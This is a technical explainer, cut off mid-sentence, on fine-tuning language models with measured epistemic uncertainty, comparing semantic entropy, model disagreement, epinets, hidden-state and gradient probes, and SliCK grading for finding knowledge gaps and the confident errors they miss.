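# Fine-tuning language models on measured epistemic uncertainty to fill gaps in their knowledge: methods and risks

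## Knowledge gaps, uncertainty and the training loop

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Its parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from those weights alone, without consulting a document or search tool. Fine-tuning on measured epistemic uncertainty is a way to find and fill gaps in this knowledge. Developers ask the model many questions, estimate how unsure it is about each, look up the correct answers where it seems to lack the fact, and train it further on those answers. The method appeals mainly because it saves money, since developers avoid paying for answers the model already gives. However, a model's uncertainty only partly matches its lack of knowledge, and changing the weights to add one fact can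 disturb others.

### How facts get into the weights

A model acquires most of its parametric knowledge during pretraining. At every position in a very large body of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Over a text x₁, x₂, …, this minimises the loss −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). The model learns facts as a by-product of predicting text. For example, predicting the last word of a sentence about Charles Darwin's birthplace means putting probability on "Shrewsbury". Answering a factual question is also a matter of continuing text, which is why *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) expresses question answering as p(answer | question).

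A language model rarely learns a fact from one exposure. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), each exposure raises the probability the model assigns to the fact a little, and part of that gain fades as training moves on to other text. The gains accumulate if the fact recurs often enough, but for a fact that appears in only one obituary, they may fade faster than they build up. Findings on acquisition conflict across corpora and models, as *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) points out, but the link between frequency and recall is strong enough that obscure facts are the natural place to look for gaps.

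In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) summarise what researchers think happens inside a network when it recalls a fact about a person. An early attention layer (attention moves information between positions in the text) gathers the tokens of the person's name into one internal representation. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use that representation as a key and return what the network has stored under it. A late attention layer then picks out the attribute the sentence calls for, such as the person's birthplace rather than their university. Zucchet and colleagues also distinguish knowing a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from only being able to complete a memorised sentence that states it. A network that knows the fact gives the right answer however the question is worded.

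A wrong answer can therefore mean either that the weights don't hold the fact, which is a knowledge gap, or that they hold it but an ordinary question fails to bring it out, which is a recall failure. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no access to the weights. The tester gives the model the passage that leads up to the fact in its original source, stopping just before the fact, and checks whether the model completes it. The fact counts as stored if the model does so in more than half of its attempts. The paper uses "recall failure" only for stored facts that the model can't produce even when it reasons at length before answering. The wider sense is more useful for choosing training data, because an ordinary question still fails to bring out a fact that surfaces only after long reasoning. Filling a gap requires new information,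 while fixing a recall failure requires better access to information the model already has.

### What further training changes

To add facts after pretraining, developers can train on two main kinds of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions with target answers, and raises the probability of each answer token given the question and the answer so far. Continued pretraining uses plain documents and the original objective, so every token is a target. Question-answer pairs help because they resemble the way people will later use the model, but this also makes the results harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that a better score after supervised fine-tuning may come from learning the answer format rather than the fact.

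How much of the network to alter is a separate choice. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so at the outset the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter 131,072, under one per cent. Developers can remove the adapter again or merge it into the weights.

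LoRA can be used with either kind of data because it does not depend on the training objective; *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), for instance, applies it to continued pretraining. However, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter as a memory whose finite capacity grows with rank. The choice of layers also matters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, whereas *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, recommends adapting all layers, especially the feed-forward ones. This recommendation is consistent with the view that feed-forward layers store facts, though the article's tests concern instruction following and reasoning more than stored facts.

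### Two sources of uncertainty

Teodora Lisk is an invented nineteenth-century botanist, born in the invented village of Varno. A model that has seen her name once or twice in training, but never her birthplace, may answer "Vienna" when asked where she was born, then "Prague" on a second try and "Brno" on a third. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and one reliable sentence stating her birthplace would remove it.

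Now ask the same model for the capital of Georgia. It may answer "Tbilisi" six times in ten and "Atlanta" the other four, with perfect knowledge of both the country and the American state. This uncertainty is aleatoric. It belongs to the question, and no amount of further training on geography will make one reading the correct one. (Rewording the question would help, but that makes it a different question.)

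Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard introduction to this distinction, which is older than language models. It is attractive for training because more information can, by definition, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can therefore show developers where to gather data, as Wang and Holmes (2024) note in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that well-curated question sets contain little ambiguity, but concedes that some remains. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models. Recall failures are a possible reason to agree, because when a model has stored a fact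 but fails to recall it, its answers vary just as they would if the fact were missing.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the common comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

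They also argue that pretraining pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration. At a minimum of the loss, scaling the model's more confident probabilities up or down can't lower the loss any further. Later training with other objectives can disrupt this calibration. Their argument implies that calibration will not eliminate errors. On arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining must have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, one should expect it to get at least a fifth of them wrong.

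Calibration is distinct from knowledge; *PROOF* (2026) calls confidence quality and factual coverage "independent axes". A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks a lot of knowledge. A well-calibrated model can also make many errors in its high-confidence answers. Suppose a calibrated model answers 10,000 questions at 95% confidence and 1,000 at 30%. It gets about 500 of the first group wrong and about 700 of the second. Training on every low-confidence question would leave the 500 high-confidence errors uncorrected.

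### The loop

The whole procedure has six steps, each of which feeds the next.

1. Ask. This step takes in the model and a pool of questions. It gives out several answers per question, sampled with some randomness so that any disagreement can show.
2. Measure uncertainty. The sampled answers go in, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them, and one score per question comes out. A common score is semantic entropy, the spread of the answers after grouping those with the same meaning.
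3. Select. The scores go in, together with a threshold or a budget. Out comes a shorter list of questions, normally those with the highest uncertainty.
4. Obtain correct answers. Human annotators, reference works or another model turn the list into question-answer pairs, or into documents that state the facts.
5. Train. The pairs or documents and the current model go in. A model with altered weights, or with a new adapter, comes out.
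6. Measure again. This step takes in the altered model, the selected questions in fresh wordings, and a set of held-out known facts, meaning facts the model knew beforehand and that the training left out. It gives out a count of gaps closed and of facts lost, and with it a decision on whether to go round again.

*KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs the first five steps as a single algorithm, with semantic entropy as the score. The algorithm ends with a fine-tuned model, which is evaluated separately. Like plenty of work on the subject, it leaves out the sixth step, so it is strictly speaking a pipeline rather than a loop.

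The question of Lisk's birthplace can go through all six steps. The developers sample ten answers and get "Vienna" four times, "Prague" three times, "Brno" twice and "Graz" once. The uncertainty score is high, so the question makes the list. An ambiguous question, such as one about the capital of Georgia, may also make the list and waste a place. An annotator finds "Varno" in a biographical dictionary. Before training, a careful developer might also give the model the opening of that dictionary entry, cut off just before the village's name. If the model completes it with "Varno", it had the fact but failed to recall it. If it does not, the developers write a question-answer pair, or several differently worded sentences that state the fact, and train the model until "Varno" becomes the probable answer.

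Asking the original question again would now prove little, because the model may have memorised the string. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) use a stricter test with their own invented facts. They train only on paraphrased statements, then test with question formats that never occur in the training data. For Lisk, that could mean asking which village she came from, whether she came from Vienna, and which botanist came from Varno. Retesting the held-out known facts is just as important. If the model used to place Darwin's birth in Shrewsbury and now places it in Varno, the training has linked the village to botanists or naturalists in general, and the model has lost one fact while learning another.

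### Four cases

Steps two and three use only the model's own answers. Step four reveals whether an answer is correct, but only for questions already on the list. It therefore helps to consider correctness and confidence separately, which gives four cases. In the table, a model counts as "right" if its most frequent answer is correct, and "sure" if its answers agree.

| Case | Ten sampled answers on Lisk's birthplace (correct: Varno) | Effect of selecting by uncertainty |
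|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | Varno 10 | Passes over the question, saving the cost of an answer |
| Right but unsure | Varno 5, Vienna 3, Prague 2 | Selects a fact that the weights probably hold already |
| Wrong and unsure | Vienna 4, Prague 3, Brno 2, Graz 1 | Selects a likely gap |
| Wrong but sure | Vienna 10 | Passes over the question and leaves the error in place |

The procedure is meant for facts on which a model is wrong and unsure. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, it gave three different dates, all incorrect. Confident errors, where the model is wrong but sure, are more troublesome. A model could easily make one about Lisk's birthplace if she spent her career in Vienna and every text about her mentions the city, or if a popular website had her birthplace wrong and others copied it. Yin and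 colleagues define the unknown as whatever a model cannot answer consistently, so a confident error counts as known under their labels.

The borders between the cases are partly a matter of convention. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use six categories and count a fact as known if the correct answer appears even once among the samples. By that rule, nine answers of "Vienna" and one of the correct "Varno" would make Lisk's birthplace weakly known, whereas by the majority rule the model is wrong and fairly sure. Fang and Tang also report the shares of facts that improve, get worse or stay the same between training stages, which is a useful format for step six. A model can also decline to answer. *FAITH* (2026) gives refusals separate categories and counts a refusal as a good outcome when the model lacks the fact, although the gap remains.

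### Two opposite uses of one measurement

Once developers have a list of facts that a model seems not to know, they can either train on those facts or remove them from the training set and fine-tune only on what the model already knows. *KA2L* takes the first approach, which follows directly from the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the reducible kind. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists prioritizing informative training examples as one way to reduce it. The second approach is meant to keep new facts from damaging old ones. Zucchet and colleagues warn that training on new individuals can quickly corrupt the associations that feed-forward layers already store.

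The choice depends partly on what the training is for. A developer who wants a model to answer briefly or in a fixed format can teach that with familiar facts and loses nothing by leaving Lisk out. A hospital whose model lacks the dosage rules for a new drug has to train the model on those rules or supply them in a document whenever someone asks, because more practice on old drugs won't help. Developers can't tell which situation they are in by measuring uncertainty. The measurement also misses confident errors in both cases, so the developer who filters by uncertainty may keep an error in the training set as a known fact, and the hospital may never look up the correct answer.

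## Measuring what a model does not know

Developers can estimate a model's uncertainty from one answer, from many answers, from several models, or from the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. None of these methods needs the correct answer to the question it scores, although some need correct answers to other questions beforehand. SliCK always needs the correct answer because it grades the model's answers against it. This matters because selecting questions by uncertainty is supposed to reduce the work of looking up correct answers. Logarithms below are natural, so entropies are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

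### The probability of a single answer

The cheapest score uses one answer. For an answer with tokens s₁ … s_N to a question x, the average negative log-probability is

−(1/N) Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x).

The score is 0 if the model gave every token in the answer a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. Developers with access to the token probabilities can compute it without running the model again after it generates the answer.

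The score is divided by N because every extra token multiplies the probability of the whole answer by a number below one, which makes long answers look uncertain merely for being long. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this division in effect assumes that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length. Dividing can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model answers the question about Teodora Lisk's birthplace with the single token "Vienna", at a probability of 0.4. The score is 0.92. If it instead writes "She was born in Vienna", with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.4, the score drops to 0.24, although the model is no surer of the city.

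The wording of an answer also distorts the score. A model may assign a high total probability to Paris being the capital of France but divide it between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so that each wording gets a lower probability than the answer they share. A low sequence likelihood also can't by itself show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes.

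### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues dealt with the wording problem by measuring the spread of meanings instead of token sequences. Developers sample several answers to the same question, typically ten. A second language model, usually a much smaller one, then sorts the answers into groups. It puts two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must accept the other. Entailment has to run both ways because a precise answer entails a vague one but not the reverse. For example, "a village near Brno" entails "somewhere near Brno", but a model that alternates between them is not giving the same answer each time. The sorting model receives the question along with each answer, since "Varno" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the sorting was right for 92.7% of them on a set of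 trivia questions and 95.5% on a set of questions about passages.

The last step is to take the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of sampled answers in group c. If ten answers on Lisk's birthplace split into five for Varno, three for Vienna and two for Prague, then

H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 ≈ 1.03 nats.

Ten answers split by meaning into groups of four, three, two and one have an entropy of 1.28, and ten answers with ten different meanings have the maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, whether they are all "Varno" or all "Vienna". *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example with five identical wrong answers. Grouping answers by meaning can change the entropy a lot. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three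 count as different answers and 0.33 if the first two count as the same answer.

The simpler, "discrete" version of the measure uses the share of answers in each group. The fuller version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to those answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that the two perform about equally well, which is useful because the discrete version also works when only the model's text is available.

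The choice of estimator matters more. Kuhn and colleagues originally took a plain average of −log p(c) over the groups, so a group with one answer counted as much as a group with nine. For group shares of 0.9 and 0.1, that average is 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* that the plain average is unjustified here because developers sample answers, not groups. They got better results by weighting each group by its probability, as Farquhar and colleagues also do.

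If a model gives an answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be too low. Aichberger and colleagues therefore search for alternative answers deliberately. Their method finds the tokens that contribute most to a first answer's meaning, replaces them with likely tokens that would change that meaning, and lets the model finish the new answer. It then reweights the results to correct for the deliberate search.

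Semantic entropy predicts errors fairly well. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets and measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on token sequences without grouping them by meaning. These averages include consistent mistakes, which semantic entropy isn't designed to catch.

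The method takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, plus a comparatively small amount for the sorting. It works best when answers are short. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the sorting step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made the model look unsure of a date it had right both times. Wang and Holmes describe a worse case, in which a model gives the same answer every time but supports it with different facts. Few of the full responses entail one another, so the entropy is as high as if the model were guessing. It makes sense to ask for only the answer when looking for factual gaps.

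### Disagreement between models

Suppose developers put the question about Lisk to two separately trained models. One gives Vienna a probability of 0.9 and Prague 0.1, while the other gives Vienna 0.1 and Prague 0.9. Each is fairly sure, but they can't both be right. The usual way to measure such disagreement is to take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions:

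I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ), with p̄ = (1/K) Σ pₖ,

where pₖ is the prediction of model k and K is the number of models. Here the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is 0.33. The disagreement is the difference, about 0.37 nats.

If the same two models are asked how a fair coin landed, without being told the result, both answer (0.5, 0.5). The average prediction and its entropy of 0.69 are the same as before, but each individual prediction now also has an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is 0. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard interpretation of the formula, in which the disagreement is epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual predictions is aleatoric uncertainty.

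Repeated sampling from one model can't by itself separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model that hasn't learned Lisk's birthplace may assign a probability of 0.5 to Vienna and 0.5 to Prague, just as it assigns 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails for a coin flip. In both cases the samples will split roughly evenly, however many are drawn. More samples give a better estimate of that model's distribution, but the formula also requires the predictions of other models equally compatible with the training data.

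Aichberger and colleagues make the same point for a developer who has one particular model with weights w. They write its total uncertainty as

H(p_w) + E[KL(p_w ‖ p_v)],

where v ranges over other plausible weights and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. When the predictions are over meanings, the first term is exactly semantic entropy. They call this term aleatoric and the second epistemic. The label is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that every high semantic entropy comes from an ambiguous question, since the first term counts all of the model's spread, including spread over cities that a biographical dictionary would remove. Semantic entropy does rise when a model lacks a fact. It also rises for other reasons, and the number alone doesn't show which one applies. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not distinguish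 the two kinds.

Disagreement between models can also miss epistemic uncertainty. If both models lack Lisk's birthplace and each splits its probability evenly between Vienna and Prague, their disagreement is 0. This is most likely when the models were trained on similar text. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds differences in meaning between several models' answers to the spread of one model's own answers. The combined measure predicts errors better than the spread alone, but it can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when the models share training data or design.

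The main obstacle is cost. Kuhn and colleagues chose a single model because training several large ones independently is often too expensive. An epinet is a cheaper substitute. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, attach this small extra network to an ordinary one, so that the combined output is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z).

Here μ(x) is the original network's output, φ(x) is its last internal representation of the input, and z is a random vector. Different draws of z give different predictions, which the developers put into the disagreement formula as if each came from a different model. Training pushes the output towards the right label for every sampled z, so the predictions should converge where there is plenty of data and keep varying where there is little.

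According to Osband and colleagues, an epinet outperforms ensembles of hundreds of networks while using less computation than two networks. They also used an epinet to choose training examples, which reduced the number of labels they needed. However, their language tasks were classification with a fixed list of labels, not open questions about facts. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, note that most tests of epinets used models of up to 100 million parameters and that epinets have had limited success elsewhere.

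*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition* also describes a version of the formula that varies the question instead of the model, averaging over interpretations of the question. If a question about the capital of Georgia always yields "Tbilisi" when it specifies the country and "Atlanta" when it specifies the US state, no uncertainty remains within either interpretation, so the original spread was aleatoric. Specifying that Lisk was the nineteenth-century botanist leaves the model's uncertainty about her birthplace unchanged, which suggests missing knowledge. This version needs only one model, but someone or something has to produce the right interpretations.

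### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

Sampling ten answers for every question in a large pool takes a lot of compute. A probe avoids most of this work by predicting the uncertainty from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe in three steps, without needing to know the correct answers. For each training question, they first have the model give its most likely answer and save the hidden state at one layer and one token. They then sample ten more answers, compute the semantic entropy, and label the question "high" or "low". Finally, they fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, to predict the label from the hidden state.

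Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model. Its AUROC for telling high from low semantic entropy ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. The probe worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had produced any answer. Some of the highest scores may overstate the probe's ability. On a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy, a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

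A further experiment gives better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, though it had not been trained on questions with passages.

If developers have correct answers for the training questions, they can also train a probe to predict whether a model's answer is correct. On familiar types of question, this kind of probe and the semantic entropy probes performed about equally well. On new types, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's own uncertainty is easier to find in its hidden states than correctness, which depends on the outside world. A probe trained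 to predict semantic entropy has the same weaknesses as semantic entropy, and it predicted errors less well than semantic entropy calculated from ten sampled answers.

### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues instead trained probes to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody knows the true distribution of possible next words in ordinary text, so they used a larger model's predictions as an approximation. If a small model is unsure of the next token but a large one is confident, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic, because more knowledge seems to remove it. If both are unsure, it counts as aleatoric. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation that a model may or may not know, whereas "Vänern is" can continue in many ways.

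In one experiment, a linear probe on the hidden states of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model predicted whether the 65-billion-parameter model would be confident about the same token. The text came from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data. The experiment used only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting how unsure the small model was. The probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's entropy. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the large one, the probe's AUROC was 0.94.

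However, the test left out tokens on which the large model was only moderately sure. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%, which is more realistic for a developer who can't remove the hard cases in advance. A fact as obscure as Lisk's birthplace may be missing from both models, in which case the method would classify the uncertainty as aleatoric and a developer would overlook the gap. Because the probe scores single tokens, developers would also have to convert its output into a score for a whole question.

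The same paper includes a test that needs neither a larger model nor any training. The tester takes one of the model's own candidate answers, places it in the prompt as if another document had stated it, and asks again. A model that lacks the fact should tend to copy the suggestion, while one facing a question with many good continuations should keep its probability spread among them. Wang and Holmes give a theoretical reason for this. If all of a model's uncertainty is epistemic, one observed answer removes it, so the second answer should equal the first. If the model already knows the odds, as with a coin, the first result should not change its prediction for the second.

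In practice the copying test is weak. It reached an AUROC of about 0.7 when the small model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and 0.61 when it was a 30-billion-parameter one. On Pythia, another family of models, it did little better than chance.

### Gradients as a sign of missing knowledge

Hidden states also reflect the length and style of a prompt. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a retrieved document to a question changes a model's hidden states a lot, even when the document doesn't help it answer. The paper instead uses the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. The idea is that questions the model can't answer call for a different pattern of changes from questions it can.

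GRADE runs the model on a question and calculates the gradient in each feed-forward layer, but leaves the weights alone. A gradient normally requires a target answer. One version of the method avoids this by using the entropy of the model's next-token prediction as the loss, and the other treats the model's own answer as the target. At each layer, GRADE then estimates how many independent directions the gradient covers and divides this by the number the hidden states cover. It counts directions with a "stable rank", which in the version that needs no generated answer is

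Σ λᵢ / λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest of the singular values λᵢ (the strengths of the directions). For strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the result is 2, whereas an ordinary count would give 4. Weak directions therefore add little. Taking a ratio makes the measure less sensitive to the length of the input. A small neural network receives the ratios from all layers and outputs the probability that the model can answer.

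Wang and colleagues do use correct answers to train that network. On most question sets, they sampled several answers per question and labelled a question answerable if at least 80% were right and unanswerable if at most 20% were. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and six question sets, GRADE's accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. On the two sets of simple factual questions, the version that needs no generated answer scored between 0.78 and 0.83. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, an earlier hidden-state probe had higher accuracy than GRADE for all three models, though a much lower AUROC.

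These figures exclude the questions between the two thresholds, which make up 8% to 23% of each set. A model sometimes answers those questions correctly, so accuracy on an unfiltered pool would probably be lower. Wang and colleagues also tried 500 questions on which a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. GRADE flagged 72.6% of them, and a measure based on agreement between samples flagged none. The result is promising for finding confident errors, but the model got every question in that set wrong, so the test can't show how many correct answers GRADE would flag by mistake. GRADE also doesn't distinguish a knowledge gap from a recall failure, since its training labels record only whether the model answered correctly.

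### SliCK: grading answers against the truth

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) sorts facts by how well a model knows them before fine-tuning. Its method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), estimates P_Correct, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The model receives each question in ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved examples of the same kind, such as the birthplaces of four other people. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, always taking the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some randomness. This produces ten greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

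The temperature T is 0 for greedy answers and above 0 for sampled ones. The categories below use Lisk's birthplace as an example.

| Category | Definition | Example (correct: Varno) |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct = 1 at T = 0 | "Varno" in all 10 greedy answers |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | "Varno" in 6 of 10 greedy answers |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0, but above 0 at T > 0 | "Varno" in no greedy answer and 3 of 160 sampled ones |
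| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0 and at T > 0 | "Varno" in none of the 170 answers |

Gekhman and colleagues applied SliCK to Google's PaLM 2-S model, using questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They found that 24% of the questions were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The mix depended heavily on the type of fact. Of the questions asking which country a place was in, 56% were HighlyKnown and 5% Unknown. For questions about people's birthplaces, the figures were 5% and 53%.

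The model may still have a fact in its weights when a question is labelled Unknown, which means it answered incorrectly in all 170 attempts. If it had a 1% chance of answering correctly in each of the 160 sampled attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would still get all 160 wrong about one time in five. It might also produce the fact only after long reasoning, or after a passage that leads up to it. Still, after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which supports the label. Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK, the method that assigns this label, with one that asks the model whether the correct answer is true and uses its probability of agreeing. When both methods marked the same share of questions as Unknown, the model later answered more of the other method's Unknown questions correctly than SliCK's. SliCK's Unknown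 label was less reliable with fewer than ten prompts.

SliCK checks whether a model's answers are correct, so it catches the confident errors that semantic entropy misses. But it doesn't measure how much the wrong answers vary, so it can label a fact about Varno Unknown both for a model that always wrongly answers "Vienna" and for one that names a different city every time. Developers who want to distinguish these errors also need an entropy measure.

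### Paying for correct answers

The measures place different demands on a developer who is choosing training data:

| Measure | Correct answers needed | Main work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-probability | None | One answer |
| Semantic entropy | None | About ten answers, plus grouping |
| Disagreement between models | None | Predictions from every model |
| Epinet | For training the epinet | One pass, plus many cheap draws of z |
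| Semantic entropy probe | None | One pass, after training |
| Probe based on a larger model | None | One pass, after training |
| GRADE | For training the probe | One forward and one backward pass |
| SliCK | For every question graded | 170 answers |

Suppose a developer has 100,000 questions and can afford to have annotators research answers to 10,000 of them. The developer can generate a million answers, rank the questions by semantic entropy, and have annotators research only the 10,000 highest-scoring questions. SliCK would save no annotation, because it needs the correct answers to all 100,000 questions before it can rank them. It would also need 17 million generated answers.

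A developer who already has the correct answers has little reason to infer ignorance from uncertainty, because comparing the model's answers with the correct ones shows directly which are wrong, including the confident ones. Gekhman and colleagues had the correct answers from the start because they built their questions from a database. A company with a product catalogue or a hospital with a drug register could do the same. The comparison still takes computation, which a developer could reduce by generating only a few greedy answers per question, though the resulting categories would be coarser.

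Probes trained on correctness, such as GRADE, fall in between. The developer collects a few thousand answers once to train the probe, and can then use it to score the whole pool. Kossen and colleagues' results on new types of question suggest drawing those few thousand from the pool itself rather than from a public trivia set.

SliCK is also useful after selection, once annotators have supplied the answers. If semantic entropy has picked out Lisk's birthplace and an annotator has found "Varno", grading the model's answers takes only computation. A grade of MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown suggests that the model has some knowledge of the fact but doesn't produce it reliably, while Unknown makes it more likely that the model lacks the fact.

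## Where uncertainty points to the wrong facts

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions and already has the correct answers. The model gets 600 right, but is unsure about 100 of those. It gets 400 wrong, but is sure about 150 of those.

| | Sure | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The 350 unsure questions include 250 of the model's 400 errors and 100 questions it already answers correctly. This is much better than selecting 350 questions at random, which would include only about 140 errors. But annotators never see the other 150 errors, because the model is confident in those answers.

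Lowering the threshold for "unsure" selects more questions the model gets wrong, but also more that it already answers correctly. Any threshold above 0 still misses errors on questions where all the sampled answers agree, because those questions score 0. To catch those errors, the developer would have to select every question in the pool.

Not all of the 250 errors on the list are knowledge gaps. The model may have stored some of the facts but failed to recall them. Some questions may have several good answers, but the answer key lists only one.

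### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A greater share of a larger model's errors is therefore of the kind that repeated sampling can't reveal.

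Tan and colleagues also tested how well semantic entropy detects each kind of error in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When all the wrong answers were inconsistent, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. When they were all self-consistent, it was between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC can fall below chance because self-consistent errors, by definition, barely vary, while some correct answers vary more, so the wrong answers look more reliable than the right ones. Asking a model whether its own answer was true worked a little better, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75.

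According to *Semantic Energy*, nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. The paper concludes that semantic entropy measures only aleatoric uncertainty, which fits the label Aichberger and colleagues give it. That conclusion is too strong if it means that semantic entropy can't reflect missing knowledge, because a model's average semantic entropy fell by almost three quarters when Kossen and colleagues gave the model passages containing the answers.

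The alternative in *Semantic Energy* uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall size. If "Vienna" has a logit of 20 and "Prague" one of 15, and no other token matters, Vienna gets a probability of 99.3%. Logits of 8 and 3 give exactly the same probability. *Semantic Energy* treats the overall size as a sign of how much relevant training the model has had, an idea borrowed from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. After grouping n sampled answers by meaning, it gives each group C the energy

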